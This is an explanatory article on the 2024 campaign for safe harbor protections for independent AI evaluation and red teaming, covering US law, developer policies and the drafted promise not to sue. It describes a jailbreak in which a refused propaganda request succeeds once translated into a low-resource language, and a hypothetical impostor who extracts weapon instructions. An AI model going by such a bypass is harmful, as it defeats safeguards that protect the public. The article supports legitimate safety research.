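# The 2024 campaign for safe harbor protections for independent AI evaluation

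## Why outside testers of AI systems sought protection

In March 2024, researchers at MIT, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published an open letter to AI companies. They asked the companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows stated rules (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend or restrict the accounts researchers use for such work (a technical safe harbor). More than 350 people eventually signed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning in detail.

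The campaign concerned independent evaluation, in which people test a released AI system without being hired or chosen by its developer. In commissioned evaluation, the developer selects, contracts or invites outside testers, often before release, and gives them permission for their work. An independent tester usually has only an ordinary customer account, and its terms prohibit many of the tests she would want to run.

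### How a test breaks the rules

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will write hateful propaganda. She signs up, accepts the terms of service and asks for it in English, but the model refuses. She then translates the request into a language with little text online, and the model complies. She has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Longpre and colleagues cite a real finding of roughly this kind about GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. Deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its flaws is called red teaming. In computer security, a red team is authorized to play the attacker, but AI researchers also use the term for outsiders who may have no authorization.

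A tester who asks an AI system for propaganda to see whether it will produce any breaks the developer's rules by asking. Each developer has a usage policy that forbids many legal uses, and the terms of service make that policy binding on every user. A developer can respond to a violation by closing the account or going to court. The tester can't easily avoid the violation, because the direct way to find out whether the system will produce forbidden output is to ask for it. To the developer, her requests look much like those of someone who wants the propaganda.

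Losing an account can disrupt more than one study, since a researcher may need the same account for all her other work on that model. Working without an account is also harder than it was with earlier technologies. Anyone can query a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public, whereas only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer. The main alternative is a model with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, which a researcher can run on her own machine. Longpre and colleagues found that this was one reason so much red teaming used Llama models. But researchers can't establish how another company's product behaves by studying Llama 2.

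In July 2023, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) judged in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few of the signatories had kept this pledge. They wrote that some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave concrete protection to the people doing it. A later policy brief from Stanford HAI, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, called the implementation "uneven". Organizers of the open letter wrote both assessments, so neither is neutral, but anyone can check the claim about protections by reading the companies' published policies.

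### The laws behind the contracts

Two US statutes made the threat of legal action more serious than an ordinary contract dispute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access by using a legitimate login to get or alter information they are not entitled to get or alter. Victims can also sue, usually once losses reach $5,000 within a year.

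Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). Circumventing includes bypassing, deactivating or impairing such a measure without the copyright owner's authority (U.S. Copyright Office, slides on Section 1201).

Typing a clever prompt into one's own account does not clearly do either of these things. Longpre and colleagues present both statutes as ones that developers could use, but they concede that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated. The Supreme Court had also narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, describes the Court's approach as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that someone who enters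 an area of a computer that is open to them does not violate the act, even if they do so for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a customer who asks a chatbot for hate speech does not violate the act. But the Court expressly left undecided whether a contract can close off an area or only a technical barrier can. A company could therefore try to rewrite a ban on some kind of use as a ban on access for anyone who engages in it.

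The statutory risk was uncertain, and probably smaller than the wording of the laws suggests. Longpre and colleagues argue that the risks "are not theoretical", and point to security researchers whom companies had pursued under the CFAA. Their one example from generative AI is OpenAI's allegation, in its defense against a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case. They give no example of a developer suing an independent evaluator, though the possibility of being the first may still deter a researcher who has no lawyer.

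### How software security dealt with the same problem

Security researchers faced this difficulty long before chatbots, because proving that software has a flaw can involve exploiting it. Many companies eventually published vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out what outsiders may test, how to report findings and when they may publish them. Under typical rules, researchers must leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope.

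A company can attach a safe harbor statement to such a policy, declaring that research within the rules is authorized. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, guidance from a company that runs disclosure and bounty programs for others, recommends that the protection apply by default, and that a company neither withdraw it retroactively nor decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The last condition is important because a researcher can't rely much on protection that ends whenever the company decides she acted in bad faith.

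A company's promise binds only the company, so it cannot rule out criminal prosecution under the CFAA. On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law (Marañon, 2022, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*). The department took its definition of such research from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights on exemptions to Section 1201. The definition covers access to a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must also work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the kind of device or service tested, or of its users. In announcing the policy, the department warned that calling something research is "not a free pass", and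 gave the example of someone who finds security flaws in order to extort the owner.

A second part of the policy may help AI testers more. Under the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of its manual for prosecutors, the Department of Justice will not prosecute someone for exceeding authorized access solely because they broke the terms of service of a web service open to the general public, as most chatbots are. This protection weakens once the service's owner revokes permission in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the recipient understands. The department treats any further access as unauthorized. The policy is also internal guidance, so defendants cannot enforce it in court, and it does not stop a company from suing.

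### Why "security" was too narrow a word

A traditional security flaw lets someone get at accounts, data or systems that should be closed to them. Many of the faults that AI evaluators look for involve no intrusion. A model that describes job applicants differently according to their race, or gives a teenager instructions for self-harm, does so for someone who is allowed to use it. Most jailbreaks also involve no intrusion, since the user only enters prompts and reads the replies. Some cases do overlap with security, such as a prompt that extracts private information from a model's training data, but someone testing for bias or harmful content would struggle to fit that work into the Justice Department's definition.

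Longpre and colleagues found that the companies' own safe harbors had the same gap. They mostly covered matters like unauthorized account access, and left out jailbreaks and tests for hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. The researchers proposed extending the Justice Department's definition of good faith to cover research into any unwanted behavior that a usage policy normally disallows, which they call safety research. Uncertainty about the government's wording remained in 2026, when Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the policy had given security researchers comfort but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

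### The model from social media research

For research outside security, the campaign had a closer precedent in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, which Alex Abdo and four co-authors published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in January 2022. The paper proposed a statute to protect journalists and academics who study social media platforms, and it grew out of several disputes with Facebook.

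The best-known case concerned Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy maintained at New York University. Facebook users who installed it donated copies of the advertisements they saw. The researchers' findings from these ads included large gaps in Facebook's public archive of political ads. In the fall of 2020 Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter, saying that its terms prohibited automated data collection. When they kept the plug-in running, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut off their access to the company's official research tools. (The Knight Institute represents both researchers, so its account comes from an interested party.) Journalists at Gizmodo had received a similar letter over a tool for studying how Facebook recommends friends. They had used it to discover that Facebook was suggesting sex workers to their clients as friends, even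 when the workers had carefully kept their two identities separate.

The Institute began by asking Facebook, in 2018, to add an exception for public-interest research to its terms of service. Facebook considered the request for some months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. AI developers face the same difficulty when the researcher asks a model for propaganda.

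Under the draft bill, anyone, with or without credentials, could claim protection from civil and criminal liability if their project aimed to inform the public about a matter of public concern, protected users' privacy and did not materially burden the platform. The protection covered automated data collection, data donated by users and the use of research accounts. If a case was disputed, a court would decide it afterwards, and the researcher would have to show that she had met the conditions. Three senators included the text almost unchanged in their draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

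Longpre and colleagues borrowed this after-the-fact test of conduct, but they asked for voluntary promises instead of a law. They also asked for protection from account suspension, which the bill did not contain. The Institute said explicitly that platforms could keep their technical barriers and add new ones, and no clause required a platform to restore a suspended account. The bill would have given Edelson and McCoy a defense in court, but it might still have left them locked out of Facebook. That omission would have mattered more for AI research, because nearly all of it depends on having an account.

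### Evidence that researchers held back

A chilling effect is hard to document because it consists of research that was never done. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions among themselves and with peers who evaluate AI systems, which they group into six themes. Researchers delay or narrow their studies for fear of suspension, and many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Those who find a flaw are unsure how much to publish, and sometimes tell only close contacts. Some choose less sensitive subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of more disturbing images. Researchers also lack settled norms on basic points, such as whether to warn the company before publication. The other two themes concern limited access more than fear of punishment. Some developers run researcher access programs that grant approved applicants credits or deeper access, but admission seems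 to depend on connections. Products with millions of users also rarely offer the access to a model's internals that rigorous work requires.

The testimony in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" comes from people with a stake in the issue. The paper does not report how many colleagues took part or how many projects researchers dropped. It says that, to its writers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often, but it withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. It also says that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

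The paper describes its sample as imperfect. The sample consists of people who went ahead with safety research and leaves out those who decided against it, lacked access or were deterred by legal uncertainty. For that reason, the discussions probably understate the chilling effect. On the other hand, a great deal of red teaming was being published, and the paper lists dozens of examples. Klyman and colleagues reply that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That explanation seems plausible, but they offer no figures for it.

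Nobody appears to have surveyed AI evaluators since. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted some AI researchers over their work and told some to redact findings, but again gives no count. For social media, Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 Ars Technica article in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

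The closest later measurement comes from software security. Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026 for *Under Pressure*. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat at some point. Most respondents who received one (63%) did not retract or change their work, but 44% of all respondents, including some who had never been threatened, said fear of threats had affected what they did. The respondents volunteered, and the 44% includes fear of threats from criminals as well as legal threats. Because the survey asked about whole careers, it can't show whether the 2022 policy reduced legal threats. But the results suggest that counting only retractions or lawsuits would miss much of the effect of threats.

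The terms that caused the worry were still in place well after the letter. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching a model's guardrails. The authors concluded that research into how easily guardrails fail would be prohibited, "red-teaming or not". They studied only the documents and left interviews with affected researchers to future work.

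## The March 2024 open letter and its signatories

The organizers approached the companies with their proposal before going public. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI widened its safe harbor in late January 2024 in response to an early draft. Sayash Kapoor, one of the organizers, said in VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* that they had contacted people at some of the companies to start a dialogue, and that most were still looking at the proposal. None had firmly committed to a safe harbor, though Kapoor took OpenAI's change as a sign that companies "might actually be willing to go some of the way".

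On March 5, 2024, the organizers published the open letter on an MIT website, together with the paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming". The paper has 23 authors from 13 institutions. Its three lead authors were early in their careers. Shayne Longpre was a doctoral candidate at MIT, Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at Princeton, and Kevin Klyman was a researcher at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Their co-authors included established professors, among them Percy Liang of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan and Peter Henderson of Princeton. In July, a version with *Position* added to its title appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field. Longpre and colleagues also gave a talk on it there on July 23.

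Several of the authors had already done the kind of testing they wanted companies to protect. Zheng-Xin Yong of Brown University had led the study of GPT-4 and languages with little text online. Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey of the University of Pennsylvania had worked on automatic methods for finding jailbreaks. The artist Reid Southen, the only author without an institutional affiliation, had found that Midjourney's image generator produced near-copies of copyrighted pictures from simple prompts. He told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times, costing him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results.

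### What the letter asked for

The letter made three main points: the public needs independent evaluation to hold the makers of high-impact AI systems to account, companies' policies can discourage such evaluation, and companies should therefore give good-faith researchers basic protections and fairer access. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who co-wrote the letter, lists these points with Anderson and colleagues in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*. ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, works on identifying flaws in AI systems.

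The signatories said that companies, academics and civil society broadly agreed on the need for evaluation. They complained that terms of service made no exception for researchers. They welcomed some companies' researcher access programs but objected that those companies chose who could take part. They also warned against repeating the experience of social media.

The signatories told companies that disempowering independent researchers was against the companies' own interests. In their paper, Longpre and colleagues reason that outsiders find flaws before those flaws cause major harm, and so do some of the work of a company's own safety team. Longpre also told VentureBeat that companies could use the research community "to their advantage". However, a company that gains from learning about a flaw may also suffer from the publicity. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs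 "a more robust engagement with counterarguments" and that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently.

The letter made two requests, which DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reproduces. The one for legal protection was that companies "indemnify" good-faith research into safety, security and trustworthiness, as long as researchers followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The organizers seem to have meant only a promise not to sue, although indemnifying someone normally means covering their losses. The wording they drafted for companies in the paper makes that promise but doesn't offer to pay anyone's costs. They had also used "indemnifying" in the paper's abstract, and replaced it with "protecting" in the ICML version.

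On access, the signatories asked that independent reviewers, instead of the companies, assess researchers' applications to evaluate a model. They expected this to protect researchers who follow the rules from "counterproductive account suspensions" and to ease concerns about companies choosing their own evaluators.

In the paper, the organizers instead ask companies for the technical safe harbor, a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers' accounts. A company can carry out that promise by having applications reviewed independently or by letting researchers appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer.

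The difference between the letter's request and the paper's commitment matters most to a researcher who never applied. A company could meet the letter's request by handing its applications to an outside panel and still suspend everyone who had not gone through the panel. Under the paper's commitment, a suspended researcher could appeal, and the company would have to reinstate her if it had penalized good-faith work. The two may be closer in practice, since the appeals process sketched in the paper would let a company suspend anyone who had not registered her research in advance. Either way, protection from suspension would depend more on prior approval than protection from lawsuits would, because the promise not to sue would cover anyone who followed the rules.

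Both requests were for voluntary changes by companies. In December 2023 the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on law and policy for security research, had instead urged governments to clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming. Drawing on earlier work by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that starting with companies could lead to deeper change, because a company that invites reports of harmful flaws has a chance to develop the capacity to fix them. ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* quotes the signatories describing what they wanted as "simple policy changes".

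### Who signed it

DailyAI reported over 100 signatories on March 7, two days after the letter's release. Mearian, writing for Computerworld, reported more than 150, and ETCentric later put the total above 300. By June 28, 2024, Klyman and colleagues were reporting more than 350. Stanford HAI published the same figure in February 2025, so nearly all the signatures seem to have come in the first four months. The launch post by Longpre and colleagues refers to "hundreds" of signatories, which is hard to reconcile with DailyAI's count unless they rounded up or updated the post.

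The signatories included academics, journalists, lawyers, artists and people from advocacy groups. DailyAI named six of them:

- Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who also co-wrote the paper
- Julia Angwin, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist
- Deb Raji, a Mozilla fellow who had written about how outsiders could audit AI systems
- Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament
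- Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University

Mearian also named Dhanaraj Thakur, research director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Subhabrata Majumdar, ARVA's president. Some of these people had been involved in the earlier dispute over access to social media data. DiResta, for example, had written a 2022 article with Laura Edelson of Ad Observer calling for such access.

Nobody in this group of eight worked for a leading AI developer. The closest to industry support in the press reports came from executives at Mozilla and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The eight were a small share of the more than 350 signatories, so employees of OpenAI or Google may also have signed, though reporters would probably have mentioned a prominent one. Any who did were publicly asking their employer to give up some of its power over users. Researchers who hoped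 to join one of these companies also had reasons for caution. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published that October, Longpre (2024) said that some feared unwelcome testing would hurt their chances of getting a job there.

The organizers sent the letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney. OpenAI and Google did not immediately comment when Computerworld asked about it.

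### How the press reported it

Nitasha Tiku covered the letter for *The Washington Post*, and the organizers linked to her article from their launch post. According to ETCentric, the *Post* reported that AI companies were "growing aggressive at shutting outside auditors out of their systems". The timing also helped the campaign, because Reuters had reported OpenAI's hacking allegation against *The New York Times* about a week earlier, and both DailyAI and VentureBeat used the dispute to explain researchers' concerns. The lead lawyer for the *Times* told VentureBeat that the supposed hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products" to look for evidence of copying.

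Outsiders were already testing companies' AI products through ordinary accounts, and the letter mainly asked the companies not to punish them for it. Some of the coverage made the requests sound bigger. DailyAI described a demand that companies "open their doors to independent testing", and Mearian wrote that the signatories wanted companies to submit to evaluations. ETCentric suggested that much of the interest came from a wish to learn how companies train their models, which neither request would have required them to disclose.

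DailyAI, VentureBeat, Computerworld and ETCentric all reported the proposal without quoting a critic of it. Kapoor told VentureBeat that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses of their products, but he objected to "one-size-fits-all" terms that treat a safety researcher the same as a malicious user.

### The survey of seven developers

To support the claim that existing policies discouraged research, Longpre and colleagues compared what seven developers offered outside researchers. For each developer's main system, they marked eight criteria as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. An appendix links many of the marks to the company documents behind them. Some members of the team had worked on a similar exercise in 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies met on average 25% of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation.

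Four of the criteria concern access and rewards. The researchers checked whether the public could download the model or reach it through an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests). They also looked for a program for researchers, a bug bounty for security flaws, and access to more than the model's final answers.

The other four criteria concern protection and enforcement. To fully satisfy the safe harbor criterion, a company had to give legal protection to research on flaws beyond traditional security. The other three were whether the company explained how it enforces its usage policy, told users why it had blocked a request, and let them appeal. The table shows the marks in the March 2024 paper.

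| Developer and system | Public API or open model | Deeper access | Researcher access | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Enforcement explained | Reasons given | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
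| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, Midjourney v6 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

The seven developers earned full marks on 13 of the 56 entries, and 11 of those concern access and rewards. The other two, out of 28 entries on protection and enforcement, were for explaining how enforcement works. No developer earned full marks for its safe harbor, for giving reasons or for hearing appeals. Researchers could therefore often get access to a model, but they had little assurance about what would happen if the company objected to their tests.

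OpenAI and Meta did best, with four full marks each. Much of Meta's score came from releasing Llama 2's weights, which counted in its favor under public access, deeper access and researcher access. OpenAI got partial credit for deeper access because it let users see the model's scores for the five most likely next tokens. Inflection and Midjourney received no full marks.

In the safe harbor column, the same partial mark covers quite different policies. OpenAI's protection extended to some safety research. Anthropic and Meta protected security research but kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no legal promise. These differences would matter a great deal to a researcher choosing which model to test.

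The paper is also inconsistent in places. The main text lists Anthropic among the companies with bug bounties, but the table does not. The table is probably right, since Longpre and colleagues left Anthropic out of the equivalent list in their launch post, and the Stanford HAI brief dates Anthropic's bounty for model safety flaws to after the paper's release. It is harder to tell whether the table is right that Google has no safe harbor, since the main text, the launch post and the later brief all say Google offers some legal protection for security research. The appendix also conflicts with the table on Cohere's researcher access, which the table marks as full and the appendix as absent. For OpenAI's deeper access, and for the appeals processes at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, the appendix describes the criteria as met, while the table marks them as only partly met.

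Correcting these entries would change a few companies' marks but would not give any of them a full safe harbor. The version of the survey in the Stanford HAI brief has 11 criteria. It addresses the problem of the single column by separating protection for security research from protection for research on AI safety and other flaws, and by recording separately whether the company keeps sole discretion over who qualifies. It also adds a criterion for independent review of access, which the letter requested. The brief found that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

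The survey measured only what companies had published. A policy on appeals does not show how often appeals succeed, and a company with strict terms may rarely enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with full marks for explaining enforcement, yet both were among the companies that Longpre and colleagues knew had suspended researchers. Longpre's team also emailed OpenAI to ask about exemptions for research, trying to find out how it reconciled its usage policy with its stated support for outside evaluation, but received no reply.

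## The proposed promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues drafted the legal safe harbor as a short text that a company could add to its vulnerability disclosure policy. In the opening sentence, the company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the policy's rules. The word "threaten" matters because a lawyer's letter can be enough to stop a project. The next four clauses each deal with a different legal risk, and a list of what the researcher must do in return follows them.

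### The four clauses

The tester in the earlier example finds that a chatbot refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in a rarely used language. She has an ordinary account, no agreement with the developer beyond its standard terms, and no lawyer.

In the first clause, the developer promises not to make a DMCA claim against the tester for getting around the technical measures that protect its services. Otherwise, the developer could argue that its filters are such a measure and that she bypassed them by translating her requests. The argument looks weak, because these filters control what the model writes, while Section 1201 concerns access to copyrighted works, but she would need a lawyer to make that point. Security researchers had already won an exemption from Section 1201, as the organizers noted in their launch post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but in 2023 a petitioner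 asked for a new one to cover research on bias in generative AI. With this clause, the tester would not need an exemption to be protected from a DMCA claim by the developer.

In the second clause, the company says it considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. Without this declaration, a researcher's legal position depends partly on whether a contract can make access unauthorized, a question the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*. The declaration would make it hard for the company to argue in court that she lacked permission. It might also help her against a prosecutor, who would have to show that she lacked authorization even though the computer's owner says she had it.

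This clause refers to "your security research", although the organizers wanted to protect research well beyond security. Elsewhere they define the scope as any behavior of the AI system, including behavior the usage policy disallows, so a court would probably read the clause broadly. A company copying the clause would still do better to delete the word "security".

The third clause deals with the one rule the tester has clearly broken, the usage policy's ban on asking for harmful content. The company waives any terms that would prohibit the research, but only for the purpose of that research. Her test requests would then no longer breach the contract, but she would still breach it if she later used the same trick to write propaganda for a client.

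Under the fourth clause, if someone else takes legal action against the tester, the company will "take steps to make known" that she was doing good-faith research. For example, if she published a chatbot answer that falsely accused someone of a crime, and that person sued her for defamation, a statement from the company could help her explain where the text came from and why she had asked for it. The statement would not end the case or pay for her defense, and the company would choose which steps to take.

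None of the four clauses keeps her account open. The organizers proposed a separate commitment for that.

### What the tester must do in return

Longpre and colleagues took the researcher's duties from existing rules for security research:

- Test only the systems that the company lists as in scope.
- Report flaws promptly.
- Keep the details confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, and do not release them if that would break the law.
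- Do not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or make the product worse for its users.
- Do not intentionally access, change or use other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

The tester can meet these conditions fairly easily. She checks that the chatbot is on the list, sends a modest number of requests, writes to the developer once she is sure the pattern is real, and publishes about three months later. If she instead posts her prompts online on the day she finds the flaw, she loses the promise, and the developer can sue her on any claim it had before. The draft makes no allowance for small lapses, so on a strict reading, a tester who publishes on day 89 is as open to a lawsuit as one who never contacted the company.

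Some of the duties fit AI models less well than conventional software. The privacy rule is the hardest to apply, because models can reproduce personal information from their training data, as several research teams have shown. A researcher measuring how often this happens has to continue after the first leak and will want to keep the output as evidence, but the draft would require her to stop and delete it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of good faith may need to change as models create new kinds of harm.

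The company also writes the rules the researcher must follow. It could leave its newest model off the list, or set a confidentiality period so long that the findings are out of date when published. The organizers wanted the protection to cover all flaws in a system, but a company could publish their four clauses word for word and still cover much less.

### OpenAI's "hacking" claim against *The New York Times*

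The organizers' one example of such a legal threat in generative AI came from a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and on February 26, 2024, OpenAI asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss parts of the suit. According to Carrier Management (2024), OpenAI said the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms of use to make ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles. OpenAI also said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. But it did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). Longpre and colleagues therefore overstate the episode somewhat when they write that OpenAI tried to get the lawsuit dismissed by alleging hacking.

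Despite the allegation, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims against OpenAI go ahead in March 2025 and dismissed some others, as Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reported. In his opinion, he cited the more than 100 pages of sample outputs that the *Times* had filed with its complaint, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

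The argument over copied text then moved from the newspaper's own prompts to those of ordinary users. Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In a brief filed on October 23, 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). On November 2 the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The hacking allegation seems never to have become a separate legal claim.

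The promise would probably not have covered the *Times*, because good-faith researchers must use their results mainly to improve safety or security, and the newspaper used its results to support a copyright claim. Still, the episode suggests that a developer may call prompts that break its terms "hacking" when it is in a legal dispute with the person who wrote them. The second and third clauses would make that accusation harder to bring against a researcher who had followed the rules.

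### Who decides what counts as good faith

Every clause depends on the tester having acted in good faith, so it matters a great deal who decides whether she did. In their policies at the time, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. Longpre and colleagues call removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. They argue that such discretion leaves companies with clear ways to stifle research.

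The developer has an interest in the outcome, because it judges the tester's motives after seeing findings that may embarrass it. Even if the developer always judged fairly, the tester would have to decide whether to run the test before knowing what the developer would conclude. If she asked a lawyer whether she was safe, the lawyer could only tell her that that depended on the developer.

The organizers wanted a court to make the final decision. If the developer sued despite its promise, the tester would have to show that she had tested only the listed systems, reported the flaw and waited the agreed time, all of which she could document as she worked. Going to court would still be expensive, even if she won. The promise would probably help most by deterring companies from suing, because the defendant could cite it in court.

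The draft clauses don't specify who decides whether research was done in good faith. If a company published them unchanged, a court would probably decide this as a question of fact. But a company could also adopt all four clauses and add a sentence reserving the decision to itself.

A company that gave up sole discretion could still dispute a claim of good faith and sue someone it believed had broken the rules, but it would have to prove its case.

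### Bad actors posing as researchers

A developer may fear that people who want propaganda or malware will call themselves researchers. Facebook gave a similar reason for refusing the Knight Institute's request in 2018. Longpre and colleagues, following Abdo and his co-authors, reply that the protection depends on people's conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, and not on who they claim to be. On this view, a safe harbor would enable no more malicious use than there would be without one.

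The reply works well for an ordinary impostor. Suppose a man uses the rare-language trick for a month to produce propaganda and, when the developer notices, says he was testing the model. He reported nothing and spread the results, so the promise does not protect him. The developer can also close his account in the meantime, which the legal promise does not prevent. Fear of a lawsuit probably wasn't deterring him anyway, because lawsuits are slow and he may have signed up under a false name.

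The promise works less well when someone with bad intentions follows all the visible rules. He might get a model to give him instructions for making a weapon, report the flaw the same day, stay silent for 90 days and keep the instructions. He would look like an honest tester, and a court would struggle to find out what he had done in private. The draft requires researchers to delete other people's data but not dangerous output. Longpre and colleagues mention that disclosure policies typically set extra criteria for the most dangerous exploits, but propose none themselves. A company could require testers to stop once they have established that a flaw exists and to destroy what the model produced.

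Even so, the promise gives this man little he did not already have. He could have obtained the same instructions without telling anyone, and his report at least alerts the developer to the flaw. The objection is stronger against a promise to keep accounts open, because suspending an account can stop misuse while it is happening. Longpre and colleagues say that these trade-offs need more empirical study. They give no figures on how often people have abused existing safe harbors for security research, which would be a good place to start.

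### What a company cannot promise

A company can give up only its own claims. If the tester reached the model through another company's cloud service, she also agreed to that company's terms, which the developer cannot waive. Someone whose private details she published could sue her too. In these cases, the promise gives her only the supporting statement in the fourth clause.

Longpre and colleagues wrote the text for US law. The opening promise has no geographical limit, so it would seem to rule out a suit by the developer in any country. But the more specific clauses name American statutes, and a tester in Britain or India might need similar assurances about the laws there. The organizers left this for future work. They noted that companies might apply different policies based on a person's location, so the same test could be protected in one country but not in another.

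The company also has no power over criminal law. Some violations of Section 1201 are crimes if committed willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, a condition academics would rarely meet. Many CFAA violations are also crimes. The company's authorization might help a researcher accused of one, but it makes no difference for some other offenses.

Testing an image generator for child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. To learn whether the safeguards work, a tester has to ask for an illegal image, and if the safeguards fail, she has created one. In Britain it is a crime to create, possess or distribute such images even if AI made them (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet*, 2026). According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), criminal liability also prevented developers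 from doing this testing on their own models. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the proposed change in the law, wrote more cautiously that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for such testing, and warned that a reliable safe harbor might need a statute. Britain has since enacted part of such a safe harbor, a defense for authorized testers. The government proposed it on November 12, 2025, and Hanson presented it to the House of Lords on November 27, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection.

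Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain crimes involving child abuse material, extreme pornography, and intimate images made or shared without consent. The testing can involve a model built to produce such material or a general model that people might misuse to do so. The section took effect on June 29, 2026, but it protects no testers until the minister makes the regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The minister does not appear to have made them by early December 2026.

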